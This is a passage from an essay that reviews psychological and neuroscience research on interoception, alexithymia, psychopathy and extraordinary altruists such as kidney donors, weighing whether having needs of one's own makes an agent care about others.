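Ainley and colleagues expected similar links, but found none in four experiments with 277 people in total. Among 86 students, accuracy did not predict any scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, and its correlation with empathic concern was 0.002. Another 34 students answered a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how easily they catch other people's moods. Accuracy did not predict this either (*r* = 0.13).

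The other two experiments took place at the Science Museum in London. In one, 97 visitors tried to identify emotions from photographs of people's eyes. In the other, 60 visitors followed instructions to move objects on a screen. The "director" giving the instructions could not see all the objects, so the visitors had to work out which ones he meant. Visitors who counted their heartbeats more accurately did no better at either task.

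These results are good evidence against a strong link, but not against a weak one. Even the sample of 86 students could easily miss a true correlation of 0.2. The museum tasks also tested whether people could work out another person's state or viewpoint, which they might do without sharing that person's feelings.

Ainley and colleagues suggest that good interoception may have two opposing effects. People who sense their bodies well tend to have stronger emotions, which could make them share other people's feelings more, but they may also distinguish themselves more clearly from others, which could reduce that sharing. This would explain why Grynberg and Pollatos found more compassion in these people without more distress. But, as with hunger, the idea is hard to test unless someone predicts which effect will be stronger.

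The newest meta-analysis, *Linking the inner and outer mental representations of the body* (Canino, Torchia and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable. It combined 21 studies with 3,466 participants and found that accuracy and self-reported sensibility were both associated with better social cognition, and that the association was stronger for empathy than for working out what others think. Those totals include studies of how people represent their bodies' movement and outer form, so the evidence on interoception alone is smaller.

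It's also unclear which kind of empathy is involved. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023) reports that people who believed they sensed their bodies accurately had more cognitive empathy but no more affective empathy. If this pattern is general, reading one's own body helps with step 2 of the chain but contributes little to step 3.

### Guessing the count

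A volunteer can do well at the counting task without feeling any heartbeats. Suppose a man's heart also beats 72 times a minute. He can't feel it, but he knows that hearts beat about once a second, so he counts seconds and reports 25, 35 and 45 beats. He scores 0.83 in every interval, well above the woman who tried to count what she felt.

Desmedt and colleagues have criticised the task for this reason, and later researchers have changed their instructions in response. *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge* (2026) describes telling participants to report only beats they actually felt. It lists other influences on the score, including body fat, blood pressure and people's beliefs about their heart rate. *Interoceptive abilities facilitate taking another's spatial perspective* (2023) mentions evidence that people do better when the sensor presses on the finger, because the pressure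 makes the pulse easier to feel.

Guessing might also explain why people with faster hearts scored lower in all four of Ainley and colleagues' experiments. Someone who always guesses 60 beats a minute scores 1.00 if their heart beats 60 times and 0.67 if it beats 90 times. Ainley and colleagues suggest a physical cause, such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, and both explanations could be true.

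This problem weakens the evidence on both sides. Guesses add noise that could hide a real link with empathy, so the null results are less informative than they look. Combining many studies does not remove an error that most of them share. The study of spatial perspective checked for one form of guessing and found that people who estimated time well did not get better counting scores, so guesswork is unlikely to explain everything.

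Heartbeat tests may also be a poor measure of how well people sense the rest of their bodies. The woman at the bus stop understands the shivering man through her experience of cold, not through her pulse. Ainley and colleagues cite evidence that people who perceive their heartbeats well also tend to sense their stomachs well. *There is no such thing as interoception* (2025) disputes that these abilities form a single sense, partly because anxiety and depression relate differently to accuracy for heartbeat, breath, stomach and temperature. If the paper is right, a heartbeat score is weak evidence of whether someone notices that they are cold or hungry.

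### People who can't tell what they feel

Alexithymia concerns emotions more directly. People who have it also find it hard to tell an emotion from the bodily arousal that comes with it. Researchers usually measure it with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire with the usual weaknesses of self-report.

In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia* (2010), Bird, Silani and colleagues put the frequency of alexithymia at about 10 per cent of the general population, and cited studies that found severe alexithymia in about half of autistic people. They suspected that alexithymia was responsible for much of the lack of empathy that many psychologists had attributed to autistic people.

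The researchers screened a larger pool of volunteers to find 18 autistic men and 18 non-autistic men with similar alexithymia scores, ages and IQs. Most of the men brought a partner, relative, friend or carer, and the four who could not were paired with a researcher they knew. In the scanner, coloured arrows showed when the other person was about to feel pain. The men did not have to interpret a face or describe their feelings, so difficulty with either could not be mistaken for a lack of empathy.

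The left anterior insula responded less to the other person's pain in men with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic. After accounting for alexithymia, the researchers found no difference in this response between autistic and non-autistic men.

With only 18 men in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of autism. Five of the autistic men also scored below at least one of the two cut-offs in a standard assessment of autistic behaviour, so the results may not apply to people with more pronounced traits. Since the insula responds to anything that stands out, a weak response could mean that a man paid less attention to the arrow rather than that he cared less about the person in pain.

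Later studies disagree about how much alexithymia explains. According to *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* (2023), Mul and colleagues found that alexithymia contributed to the difference between autistic and non-autistic people in affective empathy but not in cognitive empathy. Lassalle and colleagues again found weaker brain responses to others' pain in people with more alexithymia. Contrary to Bird's account, Shah and colleagues found that an autism diagnosis predicted both kinds of empathy better than alexithymia did. However, they did not separate personal distress from empathic concern, and the two might relate to autism differently.

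Other evidence suggests that autistic people don't generally lack empathy. *The Current View on the Paradox of Pain in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2022) calls the findings contradictory, but describes a study in which pictures of an injured hand strongly activated the insula and cingulate cortex in both autistic and non-autistic people, and widened both groups' pupils equally. Autistic people also don't seem to be consistently worse at sensing their heartbeats. In *Interoception in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, Klein, Witthöft and Jungmann (2025) found no systematic relationship between autism and heartbeat accuracy.

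The link between alexithymia and reduced empathy also appears outside autism research. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* (2017) reviews studies of both healthy people and patients, including one in which people with high alexithymia saw less pain in others' faces. *No Words for Feelings?* (2020) compared 24 highly alexithymic people with 26 others and found that the alexithymic group had more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex during empathy tasks. They may have been working harder to understand what other people grasp easily, as Danziger suggested of the patients who had never felt pain.

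### Whether they give less

How well people read their own bodies matters more to the argument if it affects what they will give up for others. *People with higher interoceptive sensitivity are more altruistic* (Piech, Strelchuk and colleagues, 2017) tested this with money. Volunteers made 60 choices between a sum for themselves and a larger or smaller sum for an anonymous stranger, such as 52 pence for themselves or £1.04 for the stranger. The researchers picked two of the choices at random and paid them out.

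Volunteers heard beeps and judged whether the beeps were in time with their heartbeat. Guessing a typical heart rate helps less with this task than with the counting task. Those who judged better gave more, both in a first experiment with 30 people (*r* = 0.44) and in a second with 57 (*r* = 0.32). An empathy questionnaire did not predict giving in either experiment.

In the second experiment, the researchers also trained about half the volunteers by giving them feedback on their answers. These volunteers became 10 per cent better at detecting their heartbeats, but no more generous. This is the study's most important result because it's the only one that tests cause and effect. If sensing the body more clearly made people kinder at the moment of choice, the training should have made them at least slightly more generous. But the training was brief, and the researchers suggest that a link between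 sensing the body and generosity might develop over years of helping others and noticing how it feels.

Both samples were small, and the real stakes never exceeded £6. Piech and colleagues argue that the link is specific to interoception because people with a keen sense of smell were not significantly more generous. But they tested smell in so few people that they could have missed a link as strong as the one in the second experiment. The recipient was also a stranger who showed no distress, so the game measured generosity more than a response to suffering. Interoceptive accuracy may not affect other kinds of moral choice. *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making* (2022) found that it affected only how much people regretted their choices.

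The evidence on alexithymia is more consistent. FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and Mobbs (2012), in *Alexithymia decreases altruism in real social decisions*, scanned people during a distressing task that gave them real opportunities to act altruistically. People with more alexithymia reported less distress at seeing others in pain, behaved less altruistically, and had less activity in the anterior insula. Unlike most studies that measure empathy by questionnaire, this one bears on both step 3 and step 5.

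*Alexithymic But Not Autistic Traits Impair Prosocial Behavior* (Lischke, Freyberger and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in 67 healthy adults who divided payoffs between themselves and an anonymous participant. People with stronger alexithymic traits chose less generously (*r* = −0.29), even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, depression and anxiety. Autistic traits made no significant difference. Alexithymia accounted for only 8 to 10 per cent of the variation in generosity.

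Neither study changed anyone's alexithymia, so something else could cause both the alexithymia and the lower generosity. This pattern may also depend on the situation. *Alexithymia is associated with submissive behavior in a public goods game* (Carvallo, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) links alexithymia to submissiveness when people contribute to a common pot. A submissive person may give a lot without caring about anyone who benefits.

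### Having needs without access to them

Step 1 of the chain requires an agent both to have needs and to register how well it is meeting them. A body can meet many of its needs without the person feeling anything. For example, the pancreas releases insulin after a meal to keep blood sugar within safe limits. Someone whose whole body worked this way would be as vulnerable as anyone else, but would have no feelings of hunger or cold to use in understanding another person's.

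Alexithymia is a milder form of this separation. *The alexithymic brain* (2013) reviews evidence that in people with alexithymia, the posterior insula responds unusually strongly to their own pain, but the anterior insula responds more weakly when they expect a partner to be in pain. The paper suggests that they may feel pain intensely at a basic level but have trouble representing it more abstractly. This is a hypothesis, because the two findings come from different experiments, but it would explain how someone can suffer a great deal and still be slow to recognise suffering in others.

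An agent's needs, then, can help it understand others only if information about those needs reaches whatever the agent uses to interpret other people. Needs can exist, and even control the agent's behaviour, without meeting this condition. The human evidence suggests that access to this information matters somewhat, particularly for understanding emotions, though people can partly compensate by reasoning about what others feel.

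Better access to their own bodily sensations may also make people calmer without making them more concerned for others. In *Shared Characteristics of Intrinsic Connectivity Networks Underlying Interoceptive Awareness and Empathy* (2020), a study of fewer than thirty people, those who said they trusted their bodily sensations and could direct their attention to them reported less personal distress at others' troubles, but about as much empathic concern as everyone else.

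## People with psychopathy and people who give a kidney to a stranger

People with psychopathy get hungry and tired, can be injured and usually look after their own interests. By most accounts, they still care less about others than most people do, which suggests that having needs isn't enough to make someone care. At the other extreme, a few people donate a kidney to a stranger. These donors need food, rest and safety as much as people with psychopathy do, so needs alone can't explain why the two groups act so differently.

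This comparison is the most direct human test of the sufficiency version of the claim. But it works only if people with psychopathy lack concern for others and feel their own needs as other people do. Researchers have disputed both assumptions.

### How psychologists measure psychopathy

Most studies of offenders use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, describe an interview in which the assessor scores 20 items, such as superficial charm, poor control of behaviour and callousness. Each item scores 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40, and researchers commonly use 30 as the cut-off for clinical psychopathy. Many assessors also check the person's answers against official files.

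The items form two groups. Factor 1 covers personality and emotion, including lying, grandiosity, shallow feelings and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers an impulsive, unstable and antisocial lifestyle. Studies of the general public mostly use questionnaires instead. One such questionnaire, the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, scores boldness, meanness and disinhibition separately.

One item on the checklist is callousness, or lack of empathy, which makes some findings less informative than they seem. An assessor who gives a man a high score has often already judged him to be callous, so a poor result on an empathy test adds little. But the callousness item is worth only 2 points. Someone could score 0 on it and still get up to 38 from the other 19 items, so a group of offenders above the cut-off may include some who care about other people.

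### Whether they feel their own needs

People with psychopathy presumably regulate their temperature and blood sugar like anyone else, but it is less certain that they feel pain and danger as strongly. *Pain Processing in a Social Context* cites a study by Marcoux and colleagues that found a higher pain threshold in people with psychopathic tendencies. Other researchers have linked psychopathic traits, especially meanness, to greater tolerance of pain.

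Danziger's patients had never felt pain, yet they reported as much emotional empathy as other people. A somewhat higher pain threshold is therefore unlikely to explain why someone is callous.

The gap is wider in studies of bodily arousal. Shane and Groat list studies in which people with psychopathy startled less, reacted less to impending punishment and to other people's distress, and were slower to learn that a signal meant something unpleasant was coming. But Shane and Groat also cite reviews that include studies that found no difference and a few that found the opposite.

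Interoception seems to matter less. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* reports an online survey of 515 people in which psychopathic traits were unrelated to how much attention people said they paid to their bodies or how accurately they believed they sensed them, after controlling for alexithymia. Studies that tested how well people sense their bodies have had conflicting results. One linked the impulsive, antisocial traits to poorer heartbeat detection, while another found no link between performance and either those traits or the callous ones.

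The homeostasis of people with psychopathy is intact in the sense that their bodies need the same things as other people's and regulate them normally. But they do not appear to feel every warning as strongly as others do. They appear to differ most in how they react to threats, and a defender of the shared-vulnerability claim can use that difference to defend it.

### What they say about their feelings

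*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined data on 15,016 adults from 72 articles. It included only studies that measured empathy with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index or alexithymia with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. People with higher psychopathy scores reported less empathic concern (*r* = −0.29), less perspective taking (*r* = −0.22), less personal distress (*r* = −0.14) and more alexithymia (*r* = 0.21).

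These relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.29 means that psychopathy scores account for about 8 per cent of the variation in reported concern. Most samples came from the general public, so the figures mainly describe people who are a little more or less callous than average. Some psychopathy questionnaires also contain much the same questions as the empathy questionnaire, which may make psychopathy and empathy look more closely related than they are. Meanness, for example, had a correlation of −0.62 with empathic concern.

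In the six samples that reported separate results for the interview-based checklist's two factors, neither factor was related to empathic concern. The correlation for Factor 1, which includes callousness, was −0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.26. That range is wide enough to include a moderate correlation. People who score high may also falsely claim to be kind, since pathological lying is one of the traits the checklist scores. Still, these samples don't support the idea that people whom an assessor judges callous see themselves that way.

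According to the Max Planck Society's *Psychopaths*, Burghart wanted to know whether alexithymia could explain other emotional deficits in psychopathy. If so, psychopathy would be an extreme case of the problem in the previous section, in which a person has needs and feelings but can't read them. His meta-analysis suggests that alexithymia is not the main explanation for callousness.

One of the questionnaires separates primary psychopathy, which combines callousness with low anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, which combines impulsiveness with high anxiety. Burghart and Mier found that alexithymia correlated more strongly with secondary psychopathy (*r* = 0.43) than with primary (*r* = 0.28). But empathic concern had a stronger negative correlation with primary psychopathy (*r* = −0.49) than with secondary (*r* = −0.23). If people became callous because they couldn't read their own feelings,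 secondary psychopathy should also be the type more strongly related to low empathic concern.

A larger meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), compared psychopathy with antisocial behaviour in general across 477 records and 142,692 people. People with higher psychopathy scores had a larger deficit in affective empathy (0.40 of a standard deviation) than in cognitive empathy (0.22). Antisocial groups showed the reverse, with deficits of 0.11 in affective empathy and 0.43 in cognitive empathy. So many people who break rules may misjudge what others feel, whereas people with psychopathy more often know what others feel but aren't affected by it. They often get through much of step 2 of the chain and fail at step 3.

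### Imagining a trapped finger

*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) looked for that failure in the brains of 121 men in a medium-security prison. Thirty-seven scored 30 or more on the checklist, 44 had intermediate scores and 40 had low ones. The groups were similar in age, IQ and past drug use.

In the scanner, the men looked at photographs of hands and feet in everyday situations, some painful, such as a finger caught in a door, and others harmless, such as a hand on a drawer handle. Before each set of pictures, the researchers told the men to imagine that these things were happening either to themselves or to someone else.

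When the men imagined their own pain, all three groups had increased activity in the anterior insula, the mid-cingulate cortex and the right amygdala, which helps people detect and respond to threats. The insula responded most strongly in the men with the highest psychopathy scores. When the men imagined someone else's pain, those with high scores had weaker responses in the insula and several other regions than those with low scores. The amygdala also responded less in men with higher Factor 1 scores.

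This result counts against the sufficiency version, because their own vulnerability was not enough to make men with high scores care about another person's pain. They reacted to the thought of their own finger in the door, so they had the experience that self-simulation is supposed to draw on, but they didn't apply it to anyone else, even when told to think about another person.

The men with high scores also had more activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined another person's pain. This region responds when people expect a reward, and Decety and colleagues suggest that some of the men may have enjoyed what they imagined. That is possible, but the men didn't report how they felt, and the correlation with Factor 1 was only 0.21. The correlations for the insula and amygdala were also small (about −0.27 and −0.26). Each accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the variation between men, so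 many men must not have fit the general pattern.

People with psychopathic traits do not seem to lack the ability to mirror another person's bodily state. *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy* describes an experiment in which male students watched hands in painful situations while researchers stimulated the students' own hands. Only the students with more psychopathic traits had a change in their brain's response to touch that was specific to seeing pain. The same students reported less empathic concern. A person's body can evidently mirror someone else's injury without the person minding much, which weakens the idea that mirror neurons or similar mechanisms are enough to produce care.

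### When someone asks them to empathise

Experimenters can sometimes bring out the missing response by asking for it. In 2013, Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues compared 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people. The participants watched clips of hands touching one another in ways that expressed emotion or caused pain, then watched again with instructions to feel with the people in the clips. Afterwards, the experimenters gave them similar experiences on their own hands to identify the brain regions each person used for feeling them directly.

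Without the instruction, the offenders had weaker activity in those regions than the comparison group, but the difference shrank considerably when the instruction was given. Gazzola told Medical News Today that the difference "almost entirely disappeared", and described psychopathy as "a reduced propensity to empathize" while the capacity to empathize is preserved.

Shane and Groat ran a similar test of emotional reactions in general. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole while they looked at unpleasant and neutral pictures. Fifteen of them had scored 30 or more on the checklist. The participants sometimes just watched and sometimes tried to strengthen or weaken whatever emotion a picture caused, and afterwards they rated how strongly they felt. When they just watched, those with the highest psychopathy scores had less activity in most emotion-related regions. When they tried to feel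 more, activity rose in all the groups, including in the left insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and their ratings broadly matched the scans.

Decety's prisoners also followed an instruction, but their responses to others' pain stayed weak. The wording of the instructions may explain why the two studies' results differ. Decety asked the men to imagine an injury happening to someone else, which a person can do without feeling anything, while Meffert asked the offenders to feel what the other person felt. If so, people with psychopathy can share another's pain, but thinking about that pain isn't enough to make them share it.

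These findings come from small groups, and a change in brain activity doesn't show what someone felt. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the usual interpretation of Meffert's results "somewhat speculative" for this reason. Shane and Groat suggest that offenders in the earlier studies may also have worked harder to understand the other person's pain without feeling more of it. Shane and Groat used emotions other than empathy in their own experiment partly to avoid this problem, so it provides less evidence about responses to people in need.

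### Being able and being inclined

Together, these studies suggest that the ability to empathise is different from the inclination to do so. Most tests of empathy don't separate the two. Experimenters usually show people a picture and record their response, so someone who can't share the other person's pain gets the same result as someone who could but doesn't.

The shivering man at the bus stop might instead be standing next to a stranger with psychopathy. The stranger has been cold himself, so he might be able to feel how cold the man is if a researcher asked him to. But nobody asks, and he spends the wait thinking about whether to steal the man's phone. Having been cold makes him able to share the man's discomfort but gives him no reason to do so.

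The inclination might be weak for at least two reasons. People with psychopathy may not want to feel for others, since it would get in their way. Or they may focus so narrowly on a goal that they notice little else. Burghart and Mier discuss research on this "attentional bottleneck", in which a person overlooks a victim's feelings because they are irrelevant to the person's goal. Someone with this problem might respond to suffering only when a task requires it.

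Either way, the evidence counts against the sufficiency version, which requires vulnerable agents to share others' distress without being told to. There is no experimenter with the woman at the bus stop to give that instruction. The modest version fits the evidence better, because it could hold that an agent's own needs make empathy possible, while affection, training or temperament determines how often the agent uses it.

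Inclination to empathise is probably also the better guide to who will make a sacrifice to help someone, since people are rarely told to empathise when someone needs help. But none of these scanning experiments gave the offenders a chance to give anything up, so they can't show whether empathising on request leads to better behaviour. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral dilemmas, also leaves open whether deliberately thinking about others' emotions changes the choices that people with psychopathy make.

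### The fear account

The psychologists James Blair and Abigail Marsh have proposed a two-part explanation, involving fear, for why the inclination is missing.

Blair's part is about how children learn to dislike hurting others. Most children dislike seeing another child cry. A girl who pushes her brother and sees him burst into tears feels bad, and after a few such episodes even the thought of pushing him makes her uneasy. A girl who barely reacts to her brother's tears may know that pushing is against the rules, but she doesn't come to dislike it. Decety and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, in which people with psychopathy fail during development to connect harmful actions with the distress they cause.

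Marsh explains why tears, or more often a frightened face, make so little impression on people with psychopathy. People who feel little fear have trouble recognising it in others, and may mistake the wide eyes and open mouth for surprise. Because the expression doesn't remind them of a state they know and dislike, it doesn't move them to stop what they're doing or to help.

The amygdala is central to the research on both groups. Marsh told National Geographic (*A woman who donated her kidney*, 2018) that the amygdala is essential for recognising other people's fear, and that in her team's early studies of children with psychopathic traits, the children's amygdalas responded less to pictures of fearful faces.

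This idea applies self-simulation to a single emotion. It is the most promising way to reconcile psychopathy with the shared-vulnerability claim, because it traces a lack of concern for others to something missing in a person's own experience of danger. If a weak response to fear makes people callous, then unusually caring people should respond to fear unusually strongly.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

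Marsh tested this prediction with people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. Donors go through lengthy medical screening and then an operation that leaves them in pain, carries a small risk of death and may later reduce their income and harm their health. They get no money and often never meet the recipient. Their donations may be the best evidence for step 5.

People who give a kidney to a stranger are very rare. When Marsh began, there had been only about 1,000 in the United States, according to National Geographic, and she expected to struggle to find volunteers. But so many people emailed in response to her advertisements that she had enough volunteers within days. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a more recent paper, cites estimates of about 4,000 donations to strangers in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022.

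In a study published in 2014, Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 donors and 20 people who had never donated an organ while the participants looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*, the donors' right amygdala responded more strongly to fearful faces, and they were relatively better at recognising fear. People with stronger responses tended to recognise fear better. Discover's *Seat of selflessness found in brains of extreme altruists* reports that the right amygdala was 8 per cent larger in the donors.

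These differences are the reverse of those Marsh and others had reported in psychopathy, so the result supports the fear account. But with about 20 people in each group, a few unusual brains could change the averages considerably. WGBH's *The biology of altruism* (2014) notes that most of the tests found no difference between donors and other people, and researchers who compare many measures will find some differences by chance. But Marsh already had reason to look at the amygdala because of the psychopathy research, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a difference in an unexpected region.

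The donors had also already given away a kidney when they were scanned. Donating, and receiving gratitude and attention for it, might have made them more alert to other people's fear. The experience seems unlikely to have enlarged part of the brain by 8 per cent, but only a study that scanned people before they donated could rule that out.

### Sharing a stranger's pain and fear

A strong response to a frightened face doesn't show that the observer feels anything like fear. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues tested this more directly in *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018). They compared 25 kidney donors with 27 other people. Participants waited for pain and then felt it, and also watched a stranger go through the same thing. In the anterior insula, responses to one's own pain and threat overlapped with responses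 to the stranger's more in the donors than in the other participants.

A related study, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, used machine learning to look at finer patterns of brain activity. The researchers tested whether the pattern during a person's own distress reappeared when they watched a stranger in distress, once without instructions and once after prompting people to empathise.

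While the stranger was in pain, the donors shared more of that pain than other people did, but the two groups no longer differed once the researchers had asked everyone to empathise. The donors therefore seem to differ in how much they empathise unprompted. Similarly, in Meffert's study, offenders came closer to ordinary people when they were asked to empathise.

The results for fear were different. While the stranger was waiting for pain, the donors had more similar patterns for their own and the stranger's fear both with and without the prompt, though in different regions. They may therefore have both a greater ability to empathize with fear and a stronger inclination to do so. This fits Marsh's emphasis on fear rather than pain, but the evidence again comes from small groups.

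*Is costly punishment altruistic?* found that the donors did not differ from other people in total self-reported empathy. It suggests that such questionnaires work poorly because people have to compare themselves with an average person, whom they may misjudge. For example, a donor who thinks that anyone would give a kidney if they knew how much it was needed won't rate herself as unusually kind.

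*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022), a preregistered study, compared the moral outlook of 61 donors with that of 58 similar people. The donors were more concerned about harm, but not about other moral matters such as loyalty or authority. They were also more likely to agree that people should help others impartially. Their basic values were no different, although the researchers had expected them to be. The donors seem to have a fairly specific concern for others' suffering rather than a generally stricter morality.

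### How fast generosity falls with distance

People who give a kidney to a stranger are notable for whom they help as much as for how much they give up. Many people would give a kidney to a daughter, but far fewer would give one to a stranger. Psychologists call this decline in generosity with social distance "social discounting".

In the usual method, people imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the dearest at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then make a series of choices between money for themselves and money to share with someone at a given place on the list. From these choices, researchers work out how much each person would give up for that recipient. The amounts tend to follow a curve that Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin described in 2006:

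*v* = *V* ÷ (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount someone would give up for the person at position *N*, *V* is the amount they would give up for someone at no distance, and *k* measures how fast their generosity falls with distance. Suppose two women would each give up $80 for someone at no distance, but *k* is 0.05 for the first and 0.01 for the second. They would treat a friend almost alike: for the fifth person on her list, the first would give up $64 and the second about $76. For an acquaintance at position 100, the first would give up about $13 and the second $40, three times as much.

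Kruti Vekaria and colleagues, in *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism* (2017), found that generosity fell more slowly with social distance among people who had given a kidney to a stranger than among other people. This fits their earlier donation and suggests that it was not just a single impulsive act. However, donors may also want to live up to their donation when a researcher asks them to divide some money, so the task is not entirely independent evidence of their generosity.

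*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* extended the research beyond kidney donors by surveying 347 people from six groups of extraordinary altruists, along with comparison participants. The altruists included 27 people who had received a Carnegie Medal for risking their lives to save someone. The researchers chose acts so rare that anyone who did them was unlikely to be following a social norm or trying to look good.

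Social discounting also helps show the limits of the sufficiency version. The recipient at number 100 has much the same needs as the one at number 1, and the giver's own needs don't change as she goes down the list. Something other than vulnerability determines *k*, which varies a great deal between people who are equally vulnerable.

### Doubts about the evidence

The strong results for fear have not always held up. A 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues found that people with psychopathy had difficulty recognising several emotions, including happiness and surprise. If the difficulty is that broad, a lack of fear can explain at most part of it.

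Some of the scanning evidence also fits poorly with Blair's account of distress. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, offenders with psychopathic traits had weaker brain responses than other people to every emotional signal except the sound of crying. Crying is a very clear sign of distress, so the account would predict a large difference in the response to it.

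Women with psychopathy may also differ from men. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* did not find weaker responses to others' pain in imprisoned women with higher psychopathy scores, although their brain regions coordinated differently. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* found no reduction in the amygdala's response to harmful scenes. The second result is weaker evidence because the scenes produced no detectable amygdala response in the women as a whole. The amygdala's role is also complicated in men. Decety and colleagues cite a small study in which it responded *more* strongly to unpleasant pictures in people with psychopathy.

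In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and a fourth colleague reviewed studies of brain structure in people with psychopathy. They found that review articles cited a smaller proportion of null results than the original studies had reported. Readers of the review articles would therefore overestimate how consistently the brains of people with psychopathy differ from other people's.

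Their 2020 review, *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) psychopaths dangerous, untreatable, and without conscience?*, argued that research with the checklist gives little support to any of the three common beliefs in its title. This would fit Burghart and Mier's finding that checklist scores were unrelated to self-reported concern.

If these critics are right, many people with high checklist scores do care about others, so they are weaker evidence against the shared-vulnerability claim. But a few vulnerable people who reliably don't care, whatever we call them, are still enough to refute the sufficiency version. We know without a checklist or a scanner that some people knowingly and repeatedly hurt others for gain. The critics' doubts are more damaging to explanations of why such people exist, including the fear account.

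### People who lost their fear

A few people have lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The best known, a woman researchers call S.M., lost hers to a rare genetic disease. If fear makes people care about others, she should be callous.

S.M. lacks fear in most situations. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that she handled snakes in a pet shop, walked through a haunted house and watched frightening films without being afraid, although she felt other emotions. In 1994, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she had great difficulty recognising fear in faces. So far, she fits Marsh's account very well.

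Yet the researchers who have studied her describe a friendly mother who readily approaches strangers, and they don't describe her as exploiting people. This is informal evidence, and friendliness is not the same as care. In 2010, René Hurlemann and colleagues tested twins with the same disease and found that they understood others' emotions normally but shared them less than healthy people did. Judging from these few cases, losing the amygdala seems to weaken affective sharing without producing psychopathy.

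Blair could reply that S.M.'s disease may have damaged her amygdalae gradually. If she had learned as a small child to dislike hurting others, she could have kept that dislike after she lost her fear. That would mean fear helps people acquire concern but isn't necessary for keeping it. A child born without fear would be a better test, though callous traits in children can also have other causes, including early adversity.

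In 2005, Adolphs and colleagues discovered that S.M. had difficulty recognising fear in faces because she didn't look at people's eyes, which reveal fear more than the rest of the face does. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally, but she stopped looking once they no longer reminded her. In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues found that boys with psychopathic traits also recognised fear better when they were told to look at the eyes. Here, too, people could do something they weren't inclined to do. S.M. could recognise fear without feeling it when she looked at the eyes, which undermines the simplest version of self-simulation, in which someone who doesn't feel fear lacks the means to recognise it.

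### Whether psychopathy is a partial loss of vulnerability

A defender of the shared-vulnerability claim can still argue that psychopathy is not a counterexample. Step 1 of the chain requires an agent to register how well it is meeting its needs, and people register that something may soon harm them by feeling fear. A man who feels hunger and pain but little fear lacks part of this ability. He can be harmed as easily as anyone, but he doesn't live with the expectation of harm, so the claim would predict his lack of concern for frightened people.

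Aristotle thought something similar about pity, and Rousseau about kings, and part of the evidence supports this. People with psychopathy seem to react less to threats, and kidney donors seem more sensitive to other people's fear. In Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis, boldness, the trait closest to fearlessness, was strongly related to lower personal distress (*r* = −0.54).

But the same meta-analysis makes it doubtful that fearlessness causes the lack of concern. Empathic concern was only weakly correlated with boldness (*r* = −0.14) and much more strongly with meanness (*r* = −0.62). Even allowing for the overlap between questionnaires, this suggests that fearless people are hard to upset but not necessarily uncaring, as might be true of a calm paramedic.

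It is also unclear how much less fear people with psychopathy feel than other people do. In *Parsing Fear* (2016), Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues distinguished the automatic detection of threats from the conscious feeling of fear. They found good evidence that people with psychopathy are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but weaker evidence that they feel less afraid. If people with psychopathy can feel fear, they know from experience what a frightened victim feels.

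The results on instruction raise the same difficulty. Offenders in Shane and Groat's study increased their emotional responses when they tried, which they shouldn't have been able to do if they had lost the feeling altogether. Decety's prisoners reacted strongly to the thought of their own injuries. These men don't seem to have lost the sense of their own vulnerability, though they may attend to it in an unusual way.

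The defence also adds conditions to the claim. If people with psychopathy fall outside the claim because they lack fear, then an agent must have a particular feeling, presumably early enough in life to learn from it, and be inclined to notice the same feeling in others. This is a reasonable theory of how concern develops, but it makes concern depend mostly on conditions that having needs doesn't guarantee, so it belongs with the modest version of the claim.

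Fear can also either encourage or discourage helping at step 5, as cold did for the woman with the coat. Someone considering donating a kidney may understand a patient's fear of dying better because they are frightened of the operation, but that fear is also a good reason not to donate.

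## Witnesses who help and witnesses who turn away

Step 4 of the chain assumes that once the sight of the shivering man upsets the woman at the bus stop, she will help him instead of moving away.

*Why help others?* (2023) quotes Charles Darwin's claim in *The Descent of Man* that we relieve another's suffering so that our own painful feelings will end too. The review also describes a rival view, that distressed people are more inclined to escape than to help. Researchers can test these views by changing how easy it is to leave.

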